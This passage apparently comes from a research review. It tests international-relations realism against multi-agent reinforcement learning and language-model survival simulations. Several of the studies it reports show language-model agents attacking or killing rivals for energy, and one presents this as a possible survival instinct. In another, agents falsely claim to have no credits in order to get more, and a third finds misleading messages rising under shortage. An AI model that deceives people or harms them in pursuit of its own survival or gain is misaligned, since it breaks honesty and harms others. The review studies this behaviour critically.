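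## Whether restraint comes from the agents' motives or from their environment

The agents in Gathering and the commons game were rewarded only for collecting apples. Researchers can change agents' motives without changing their environment by adding an intrinsic social motivation, a part of the reward that depends on how other agents fare or respond. If structural realists are right that character matters little, these agents should end up behaving much like selfish ones.

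Most of these experiments measure how well a group looks after a shared resource, and only a few count attacks, so a large harvest is better evidence of conservation than of restraint towards other agents.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learners a dislike of unequal rewards, an idea that economists had used to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In a group of N agents, agent i tries to maximise

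U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over the other agents j. α weights envy, the dislike of being behind, and β weights guilt, the dislike of being ahead.

For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection leave the players equal, so R and P do not change. A player who defects against a cooperator ends up 4 points ahead, so T becomes 4 − 4β. The cooperator ends up 4 points behind, so S becomes −4α.

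| Motive | R | P | S | T | When cooperating is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Never |
| Guilt (β = 1/2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | If the other cooperates with a probability above 1/2 |
| Envy (α = 1/2) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | Never |
| Both | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | If the other cooperates with a probability above 3/4 |

Guilt above 1/4 removes greed but leaves fear, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Envy makes being exploited worse, so cooperation in the Stag Hunt requires more trust.

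Hughes and colleagues tested both motives in groups of five in two games, the Harvest commons and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river for no reward. In both games, agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the agent it hits, but the victim stays in the game. At every step, the agents compared slowly fading records of everyone's recent rewards, which is probably why a guilt weight of only 0.05 had an effect.

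Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup. Two of them cleaned the river steadily, because more apples for the others meant less guilt. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where envy worked much better. A single envious agent among five kept the apples growing by fining the others when they took too many. With α = 5, the value that gave the strongest results, the envious agent loses 1.25 points for every point by which another agent is ahead. If the remaining agents are level with the envious one, a fine becomes worthwhile under the formula once the target is about four points ahead.

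Envy improved conservation by increasing attacks, but the fines wasted much of what the group gained. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that took away a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none themselves. Envy is a one-sided version of states' attitude in Wendt's competitive anarchy, and it made agents attack where selfish ones had no reason to.

### Wanting influence

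Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do, whether or not the change helps anyone. Agent k compares how agent j is likely to act after k's actual move with how j would act on average across all the moves k might have made:

influence of k on j = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

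D_KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, a_j and a_k are the two agents' actions, and s_j is what j observes. If j would do the same whatever k did, k earns no reward.

The following collective rewards come from the end of training, with five agents in each game.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
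| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

In the version based on actions, only one agent in Cleanup and three in Harvest had the motive to influence others. The one in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could infer from its movements that there were apples outside their view. In a simpler test, an agent could free another from a box or carry on eating. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence motive opened it in 88% of games.

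Wanting influence is closer to the desire for power that classical realists blame for war than to kindness. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways. A successful threat would earn the same reward as a useful signal, but signals were apparently the easier way to gain influence in these games.

One detail of the method suggests that restraint comes from the environment. The researchers discarded runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the other four then did unusually well. Losing a competitor raised the group's harvest without any change in motives.

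### Caring about how rewards are divided

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, described each agent's character by a single angle, which psychologists call its social value orientation. The angle of an actual outcome is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and the agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between this angle and the one it prefers. An agent at 90° wants the others to have everything, one at 45° wants equal rewards, and one at 0° wants everything for itself.

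The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. Populations of only selfish agents, at 0°, earned 588 points in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches, and lost about 10 in Cleanup. Populations at 90° earned 1,553 in HarvestPatch and 564 in Cleanup. Populations at 45° did hardly better than the selfish ones, earning 666 and 1. This is probably because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so agents at 45° meet their target even when they all strip the field equally.

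The altruists divided their large harvests very unequally. Equality was 0.29 out of 1 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, because most agents worked for the group while a few collected the apples. Populations with varied angles averaging 75° were more equal, at 0.76 and 0.87. They earned less than the altruists in HarvestPatch (1,168) but far more in Cleanup (1,939).

McKee and colleagues then studied one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept farther from others, and cleaned more of the river. The agents' motives clearly affected their behavior under the same anarchy, which counts against the strongest reading of structural realism.

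### Motives selected by evolution

Designers chose all the motives described so far. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used evolutionary selection instead. Each agent's motive was a tiny neural network that turned the players' recent rewards into an extra reward. Fifty agents learned to play Harvest and Cleanup in groups of five, and the program copied the motives of the agents that collected the most reward, with small random changes.

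The researchers also varied how agents were grouped. Random matching put five agents together at random. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank.

| | Random matching | Assortative matching |
|---|---|---|
| No social motive | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest | No better |
| Individually evolved motive | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest | Very high rewards |

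Neither change achieved much without the other. Under random matching, motives tended to evolve toward selfishness because generous agents had no protection from partners who exploited them. This result supports a subtler structural claim, that motives matter but the environment determines which ones spread. Assortative matching protected generous agents only because the program supplied a reliable measure of cooperation, such as the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Mearsheimer's theory, states have no such measure of each other's intentions.

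In another version, all five players in a game shared the same motive, and the program selected motives by the group's total reward. Cooperation then evolved even under random matching. In Harvest, members of the best of these groups also fined each other less than agents with individually evolved motives did, so they showed restraint as well as conservation. But selection by group success is hard to apply to world politics, because no outside process replaces unsuccessful systems of states with copies of successful ones.

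### Selfish agents in worlds that reward restraint

Selfish agents also hold back when attacking gains them nothing. In the experiments of McKee and colleagues, selfish agents fined each other so often early in training that their total rewards were negative, and then they learned to stop. Each fine took a point from the shooter and gave it nothing in return. In Gathering, where a hit left the shooter alone with the apples, equally selfish agents often kept firing. The weapon's effect on the victim probably explains much of this difference, although the studies also differ in other ways.

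The same selfish agents kept stripping the field because none of them had a reason to punish overharvesting. A fine benefits the whole group if it deters others, but only the shooter gives up reward to impose it. Without a central authority, sanctions need someone who gains by punishing. In the 2017 commons game that gain came from the environment, since removing a rival left more apples for the shooter, while in Harvest it came from the envious agent's own motive. Reputation raises a similar problem, because Wu's agents respected it after the designers had written it into their reward.

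The number of agents matters too. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish learners in a commons of regrowing apples, adding players one at a time. All five training runs kept the apples growing with two to four players, but with five to seven the agents ate everything and the harvest collapsed. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but bears only its share of the lost regrowth, and this share shrinks as the group grows. The collapse fits the expectations of both Waltz and Oye, but group size was not the only difference between small and large groups. The field stayed the same size, so each added player also made food scarcer, and the larger groups had trained for longer.

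Other worlds make a partner's survival valuable. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, worked out mathematically when two purely selfish players will share food, taking vampire bats as their model. In each round, one player gathers food and either splits it equally or keeps a larger part. A player that eats too little becomes too weak to gather. Feeding the other can therefore pay, because it may be the one that gathers next time. Both players do best to share when

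γ > 2δ / (1 − |σ| + 2δ)

Here γ is the weight of the next round, δ is how unequal the selfish split is, and σ is how much more often one player gathers than the other. If they gather equally often and a selfish gatherer keeps three quarters (δ = 1/2), sharing is best when γ exceeds 1/2, meaning they expect to play more than two rounds. If one player gathers nine times out of ten (σ = 0.8), the threshold rises to 0.83. When γ is between 0.56 and 0.83, the stronger player keeps the larger part, while the weaker player shares equally because it depends on the stronger player's health. Unequal capability can produce exploitation between players with identical motives, much as realists expect of unequal states.

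Sharing also requires that 1 − δ < 2θ/a ≤ 1, where a is the food from a successful trip and θ is what a player needs to stay healthy. With δ = 1/2 and θ = 1/2, a must be at least 1 and less than 2. If there is less food, half of it cannot keep the partner healthy. If there is more, the partner stays healthy on the smaller portion, so the other player has no reason to give it more. Players are therefore selfish both when food is very scarce and when it is plentiful. The players in this model cannot attack and need each other, whereas an agent in Gathering is better off without its rival whenever apples are short.

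### Partners that adapt to each other

Selfish agents may also cooperate because of how their partners will respond. Early agents of this kind calculated how their actions would change a partner's next learning step, based on an assumption about how the partner learned. Others observed a partner over many of its learning steps and learned by trial and error how to steer it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation between selfish agents without either method. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and could remember the whole game. Half of their games were against another learner, and half were against a simple program with randomly chosen rules that responded only to the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The learners came to cooperate with each other under these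 conditions, but they ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the simple programs or told the agents which kind of partner they faced.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, which they also tested separately:

1. Varied partners make it worthwhile for an agent to work out its partner's rules during the game and adapt to them.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. A new learner trained against it found ways to draw it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward.
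3. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate more.

The last step was fragile with one of the two learning methods, as some pairs later fell back into defection.

These agents cooperate under pressure and without any goodwill, which fits Oye's account better than Wendt's. The result fits poorly with Mearsheimer's view that uncertainty about others' intentions is a cause of competition, because agents that had to work out whom they faced cooperated, while those that already knew defected. The stakes were low, however, because an agent exploited in one round could recover in the next.

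### The same game with more and less selfish agents

*SocialJax*, the collection of games introduced earlier, offers a current comparison of selfish and shared rewards. In one set of experiments, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents:

U_i = s × r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ r_j

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 4s instead of 4, and being exploited is worth 4(1 − s) instead of 0. If s is below 3/4, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Sharing rewards removes fear as well as greed, because the victim receives part of what the exploiter gains.

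The table gives average group rewards from *SocialJax*. Each column heading is the weight an agent puts on a point for one other agent, relative to a point for itself.

| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (fully shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
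| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

Motives make a large difference in every row, but how much concern the agents need depends on the game. A weight of 0.25 is enough in Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, but it has almost no effect in the open field.

In the Harvest rows, rooms made almost no difference to selfish agents (71 against 67), and slight concern for others made almost none in the open field (70 against 67). Together they nearly tripled the harvest, to 191. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with motives and matching. Walls probably help because they reduce the number of agents that can ruin a patch, so an agent with a mild reason to spare the last apple benefits from doing so more often. However, the maps were not built to test walls alone, and the table does not count attacks.

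Willis and colleagues measured how selfish agents can be before cooperation fails, a quantity that *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls the self-interest level of a game. They began with seven agents that had already learned to deplete the commons, then lowered the share of its own rewards that each agent kept, with the rest going to the others. The group's harvest rose from 208 when agents kept 46% to 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. At 29%, an agent values a point for another agent about two fifths as much as a point for itself. In Cleanup, agents could keep only about a quarter of their rewards before cooperation failed.

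Agents that had never met others before the experiment also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more than this threshold. What agents had learned before could therefore change the outcome even when their motives and world were the same. This is close to Wendt's view that a history of suspicion or cooperation shapes what anarchy becomes.

### Motives, contracts and exploitation

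The reward-sharing formula also makes it hard to separate motive from environment. Willis and colleagues present it as a contract in which agents agree to exchange part of their future rewards. It could equally describe agents that care about each other, since a learner responds to the number it receives, not the reason for it. Realists would treat the two readings very differently, because agents that care about each other still live in anarchy, whereas a contract needs someone to enforce it. In these experiments, the program always enforces it.

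Other contracts attach payments to particular actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a rule that anyone who exploits a cooperator must pay the victim 2 points would lower T to 2 and raise S to 2, which makes cooperation best for both. Under anarchy, the payment is hard to collect. A simulation that collects it automatically can show that a contract would work if enforced, but it can't show that rivals would keep the contract.

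Social motives also leave agents open to exploitation. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group had it. This matches Fiammenghi's reading of Waltz, which predicts that competition persists unless nearly everyone is peaceful. The envious agent is a partial exception, since one in five was enough to sustain cooperation, but it did so by punishing others.

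How much harm a selfish agent can do also depends on the environment. One selfish agent was enough to ruin the open field in *SocialJax*, but it took more than one to ruin the map with two closed rooms, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. On all three Harvest maps, agents did best by cooperating if everyone else did, but by defecting once some others defected, so the problem there was fear. Willis and colleagues found that defecting was always the better choice for an agent in their commons, so greed was also a motive, although the two studies trained their cooperators differently.

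### Varying motives and environment together

A full test would train the same kind of learner with several degrees of concern for others, and place each in several versions of one world. Food could be scarce or plentiful, and the beam could remove a rival or only fine it. The test would also add a compensating authority in some versions, mix selfish and prosocial agents in some groups, and count attacks as well as apples. If a motive matters only in certain worlds, as the Harvest maps suggest, then which cause is stronger depends on the world.

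No experiment seems to have done all of this. Wang and colleagues came closest with their table of motives and matching. They also counted fines, but did not vary the food supply or the weapon. *SocialJax* tests different degrees of concern across maps and games, but these differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Willis and colleagues varied the number of players only among selfish agents. They propose measuring how scarcity and sanctions change the self-interest level in future work.

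## Language-model agents competing to survive

Language-model agents do not learn from rewards during the game, so the scarcity effect seen in Gathering may not apply to them. Several researchers have tested language models in simulated worlds based on Sugarscape, where agents can often take food by force. Unlike the players in Gathering, these agents starve if they do not eat, which can put them in the same desperate position as Jervis's hungry hunter.

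### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 by stepping onto a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They see only their surroundings and keep notes on their last three steps.

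In the harshest test, the researchers removed all the food and put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for ten moves or twenty steps of waiting. They ran the test with the standard prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked and the percentage in which an agent gave energy to the other.

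| Model | Attack, standard prompt | Share, standard prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Share, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

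Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer once the prompt called the world a game. But the added sentence changed nothing about the energy, the rules or the neighbour. If it caused the drop, GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the situation, which neither anarchy nor hunger explains. (The sentence may also have led the model to treat the trial as an experiment.)

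The sample is very small. The paper does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per cell. The sharing figures also fit six trials. GPT-4o made an average of 0.5 gifts under the game prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is what one trial with three gifts and five with none would produce. GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials under one prompt and one of six under the other. If six attacks were distributed at random among the twelve trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, since a model that attacks in 30% of trials would still show no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time.

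The researchers gave the agents no goal, but the prompt told them that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy. With no food in sight, this was the only listed action an agent could take to gain energy. Masumori and Ikegami report that milder wording, such as "attack" alone, led to similar behaviour in preliminary runs, but they give no figures, and the milder wording still presented attack as an option.

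The zeros may not show restraint either. The standard rules state that the grid has energy sources, but in this trial it had none. Many pairs searched for food together until both died, and they may have spared each other because they expected to find it.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* reports inconsistent results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the text, the model's attacks disappeared only under the standard prompt, but in the table they disappeared under the game prompt. The table is probably right, because elsewhere the text also gives the Gemini models a 50% attack rate under the standard prompt. The paper's submission history lists only the August 2025 version, so the inconsistency seems not to have been corrected.

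These trials only partly support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive. The eight models form four pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. Under the standard prompt, only GPT-4o attacked more than the smaller model in its pair, while the two Gemini models attacked equally often. Under the game prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also attacked more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 ever attacked.

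Another of their experiments helps separate self-preservation from aggression. The researchers told agents acting alone to fetch a treasure and warned them that poison on the path would soon kill them. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in a third of these trials, but always obeyed when the path was safe. Waltz's theory starts from the wish to survive, yet in the two-agent trial neither model attacked its neighbour, which could have killed it.

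### A sovereign built into the rules

None of those trials had an authority that could protect the agents. An older study, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing the effect of enforcement. It simulated nine agents run by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long out of date. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, donate or rob once a day.

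The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the robber A beats the victim B with probability

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Agents differ little in strength, so fights are close to even. With a typical difference of 0.28, the stronger agent wins 57% of the time. If the victim concedes, it enters a permanent contract under which the robber may take its goods and is expected to protect it from others.

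In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under one sovereign. This happened on day 21 in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Across 85 runs with various settings, actions changed as follows.

| Share of all actions | Before a single sovereign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
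| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The simulation's rules explain much of the drop in robbery, so the drop is weaker support than it appears for the realist view that people fight because no one protects them. Contracts never end, and when a superior concedes to someone else, all its subordinates pass to the new superior. The number of independent agents can fall but never rise. Eight concessions among nine agents are enough to leave a single ruler, and the agents' choices mainly determine how long this takes.

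The rules also make the new order peaceful. Subordinates cannot refuse a robbery by their superior, so the rules leave no way to resist the sovereign. The prompt seems to limit members of a hierarchy to robbing superiors or independent agents, and no independent agents remain once everyone serves the same ruler. The prompt also includes a warning that a superior will punish anyone who cheats in a trade, but the ruler has no action for punishing. The agents may have been responding more to being told that an authority existed than to anything the authority did.

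Before the sovereign appears, the prompt encourages robbery. It tells agents that they are self-centred and free of ethical considerations, and that their next action will be to rob if they have less than 1 unit of food. But food is not especially scarce. A farmer harvests its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yield 5 units of food on average, five times what the agent eats in a day. A farmer with its original land harvests less than a day's food only one day in ten, so the instructions explain this level of robbery better than hunger does.

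Two variations support this reading. When Dai and colleagues limited the model to its most probable responses, agents did nothing but rob and resist. When they cut an agent's memory from its last 30 events to the previous day, a single sovereign took on average more than 90 days to emerge. The prompt tells victims to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, and an agent that remembers only one day is unlikely to remember that many losses.

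A better test of enforcement would run the same agents without contracts, and would also remove the sovereign after peace had set in. *Artificial Leviathan* compares only earlier and later days of the same runs, and by the later days the agents also had more memories and different amounts of land. It shows that language models can act out Hobbes's account when the rules and prompts already specify most of it.

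### Fewer jobs, but little to gain from harming others

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied survival to the cost of running a model. Five small models earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation calls jobs, and spend energy on every word they generate. The cost of a response is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A model with 9 billion parameters therefore pays one and a half times as much per token as one with 4 billion. A model that runs out of energy shuts down until another donates some.

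Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per round from twelve to six, with mixed results. When each model's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest still stayed active for all 30 rounds. Qwen3-8B's average survival fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, two of the small models earned more for each unit they spent. The researchers suggest that a shorter list made it easier to choose a good job, and the average energy spent on deciding did fall.

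Six jobs were also enough for five models to take one each, so the shortage was mild. The models could not attack in this experiment either. In a separate variant with twelve jobs, a model could spend 10 energy to cancel the reward for a job. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times. But cancelling a reward gained the saboteur nothing, much as fining another player gained the selfish learners in Harvest nothing, so the rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint.

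Changing the goal had a larger effect than halving the number of jobs. With twelve jobs a round, no model donated when told to maximise its own energy. When told to maximise the group's energy, Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate, mostly to revive the larger models, and sometimes shut down as a result. One sentence about whose energy counted was enough to produce this self-sacrifice, so scarcity cannot explain why no model donated under the selfish goal.

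### Overharvesting without weapons

In other studies, agents share a renewable resource and can harm each other only by taking too much of it. The best known is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies the same problem, reports that most of GovSim's groups of language models failed to preserve the resource. It adds runs in which the resource is abundant or demand exactly equals the yield, to find the point at which heavy use begins to drain the resource.

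These failures resemble the "tragedy" phase in the DeepMind commons, but they are not evidence of aggression, because a group can exhaust its resource through greed, through fear that others will take what it leaves, or by misjudging how fast the resource grows back. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) checks the last possibility by also having the models solve the game's reasoning tasks. When all agents had equal power, models that reasoned more accurately tended to make the resource last longer, so poor reasoning may explain some collapses that look like selfishness.

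The link weakened when one agent had power over the rest. In a version with a king and false information, models solved the reasoning tasks accurately but still did badly because of how the dominant agent behaved. By contrast, the only armed learner in the DeepMind experiment kept its own patch healthy. It could exclude others from the patch and benefit from the regrowth itself, so the difference in property may matter more here than the difference between kinds of agent.

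Shortages may also make agents less honest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed language models running businesses and found that agents low on stock sent more misaligned messages, a category that includes misstatements. The odds were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 15%. But the result depends on which models judge the messages. The ratio fell to 1.36 or 1.31 with replacement judges and to 1.10 with a panel of three, and all of these ratios are compatible with no effect. It is also unclear from the study whether agents misled others to get supplies or checked their facts less carefully when busy.

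### Four newer models under the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes a longer survival study. Ten agents lived in each simulated town for 15 days. They needed credits to restore their energy and died if it reached zero. They could earn credits by impressing their peers, or steal them. They could also punch each other and burn down buildings. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth used a mixture.

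| Town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 |

The crime total for Gemini comes from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the totals for Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Euronews (2026). All the Grok agents were dead within four days and all the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Gemini's total is larger partly because its town lasted longer. Before adjusting for Grok's shrinking population, the Gemini and Grok towns both had roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day, so Grok's true rate was higher.

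The study does not vary scarcity, but it shows that desperation and violence need not go together. The GPT-5-mini agents failed to look after themselves and died, but they made almost no attacks. The Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes although none of them died. The Claude agents stole nothing, but in 18 cases that the researchers confirmed against the credit records, an agent falsely claimed to have no credits while asking others for some.

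Each town had the same rules, roles and starting resources, so such large differences count against the view that structure matters more than character. The mixed town is closer to the test of structural realism that uses agents with different dispositions. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. The two Claude agents lived beside them and committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, so a violent environment did not make the agents alike. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them, but the mixed town's three Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, so the roles may explain part of the difference.

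The town was only partly anarchic. Its rules prohibited theft and violence, and agents could vote by a 70% majority to punish or even delete another agent, although the program did not stop anyone from committing a crime. The prompts described physical violence as criminal, but they also listed punching as a way to restore an agent's influence and instructed the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent held this role and committed only three crimes, so violent instructions do not explain the two worst offenders. The published figures cover one run per town, though Emergence AI reports that repeated runs had the same general outcome. It tested cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

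### Varying the supply of food

The clearest way to look for a scarcity effect is to change the food supply while agents can still attack. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, did this with 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an environment described in the prompt as a "survival arena". In the main series, the food on the map stayed constant while upkeep, the amount each agent had to eat per turn, rose from 2 to 7.

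| Upkeep | Attacks | All actions | Attacks as a share of actions | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 648 | 11.7% | 3 |
| 4 | 63 | 537 | 11.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 419 | 14.6% | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 308 | 12.7% | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 201 | 9.5% | 1 |

The number of attacks fell because agents died sooner and had fewer chances to act. As a share of actions, attacks showed no steady trend. However, food was short even at the lowest upkeep, where eight sources producing 3 units each supplied 24 units a turn and the 16 agents needed 32. The series therefore compares only different degrees of shortage. The calculation for Gathering also predicted that hostility would change between plenty and shortage but not keep rising as the shortage deepened.

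An earlier series in the paper's appendix includes easier conditions. With the same number of food sources, agents attacked 6 times when they needed no food, 16 times at an upkeep of 1, and 22 times at an upkeep of 2. Each figure comes from a single run, and two other runs at an upkeep of 2 with the same number of sources had 10 and 58 attacks, so chance, rather than scarcity, could easily have produced the rise. Pasichnyk's main conclusion, that trade is most common under moderate pressure, is also uncertain because it rests largely on one run with 29 trades, while one of the early runs at low pressure had 37.

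Pasichnyk also reports no attacks when agents competed to reproduce instead of struggling to survive. That single run also used a different map, added messages and new costs, and set the upkeep at 2, so it cannot show which of these changes explains the lack of attacks.

Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues provide the best evidence in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, which reports 135 runs of a world based on Sugarscape. Each run started with 50 agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini, and average sugar per square ranged from 0.5 to 3. The winner of a fight killed the loser and took all its sugar. Attacks made up about 4–5% of decisions where sugar was scarcest and 2–3% where it was most plentiful.

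This is the same direction as in Gathering, though the effect is small. Part of it may come from differences in the agents' ages. Agents in their first steps attacked in 5–6% of decisions, compared with about 2% for those that had survived more than 75 steps. Agents died sooner when sugar was scarce, so young agents made a larger share of the decisions. Older agents had usually saved more sugar, and the published averages do not separate the effect of age from that of hunger.

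The comparison with the earlier two-agent trials, in which GPT-4o-mini never attacked, also needs care because Moroni and colleagues count attacks per decision, while Masumori and Ikegami count trials with any attack. If two agents each make ten decisions and attack in 5% of them, about 64% of trials will contain an attack. The prompts also differed. Moroni and colleagues told agents that a greater genetic difference from a neighbour made aggression more likely, although genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks.

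GPT-4o-mini agents' decisions to attack depended only weakly on whether attacking was worthwhile. Moroni and colleagues calculated whether attacking or gathering had the higher expected return in each encounter. The agents attacked in 1.41% of encounters where attacking was better and 1.03% where it was not. They could not see how much sugar a neighbour had and had a short memory of one game, which limited how well they could choose.

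The scarcity effect therefore reappears weakly in GPT-4o-mini, and perhaps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet when food goes from plentiful to scarce. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models attacked often in the two-agent trial without food, but Masumori and Ikegami did not run the same trial with food, so hunger may not be the reason. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack even without food. The differences between the newer models in *Emergence World* are much larger than any scarcity effect these experiments have measured, and no one seems to have varied those models' food supply.

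## Language-model agents in repeated security dilemmas

The survival worlds mix hunger, weapons and role instructions, which makes it hard to tell why an agent attacked. Chupilkin removed almost everything except the choice between attacking and doing nothing, then varied the number of agents, what they knew about the ending, and whether they could send messages. Realists make claims about all three, so this experiment tests their theory more directly than the survival worlds.

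### 320 games of attack or do nothing

The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs. From best to worst, they are attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, so greed and fear both favour attack. A single attack ends the game, and Chupilkin counts any game with an attack as a war. Four models each played 20 games of each version. The table gives the percentage that ended in war.

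| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last round | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Under the same baseline rules, GPT-5 fought 19 wars in 20 games and Sonnet fought none, which counts against the claim that character matters little under anarchy. But all four models fought in every game when they knew which round was last, so a change in the environment could also erase the difference. Every version of the game was anarchic, so the experiment cannot show whether an authority would have kept the peace.

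Most wars began in period 1. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars did, and the other began in period 2. Later wars were more common with three agents (6 of 65) and with a known last round (20 of 80). Sonnet fought 6 wars in the three-agent version and 20 in the version with a known last round, so it may account for all the late ones, but Chupilkin does not break down the timing by model.

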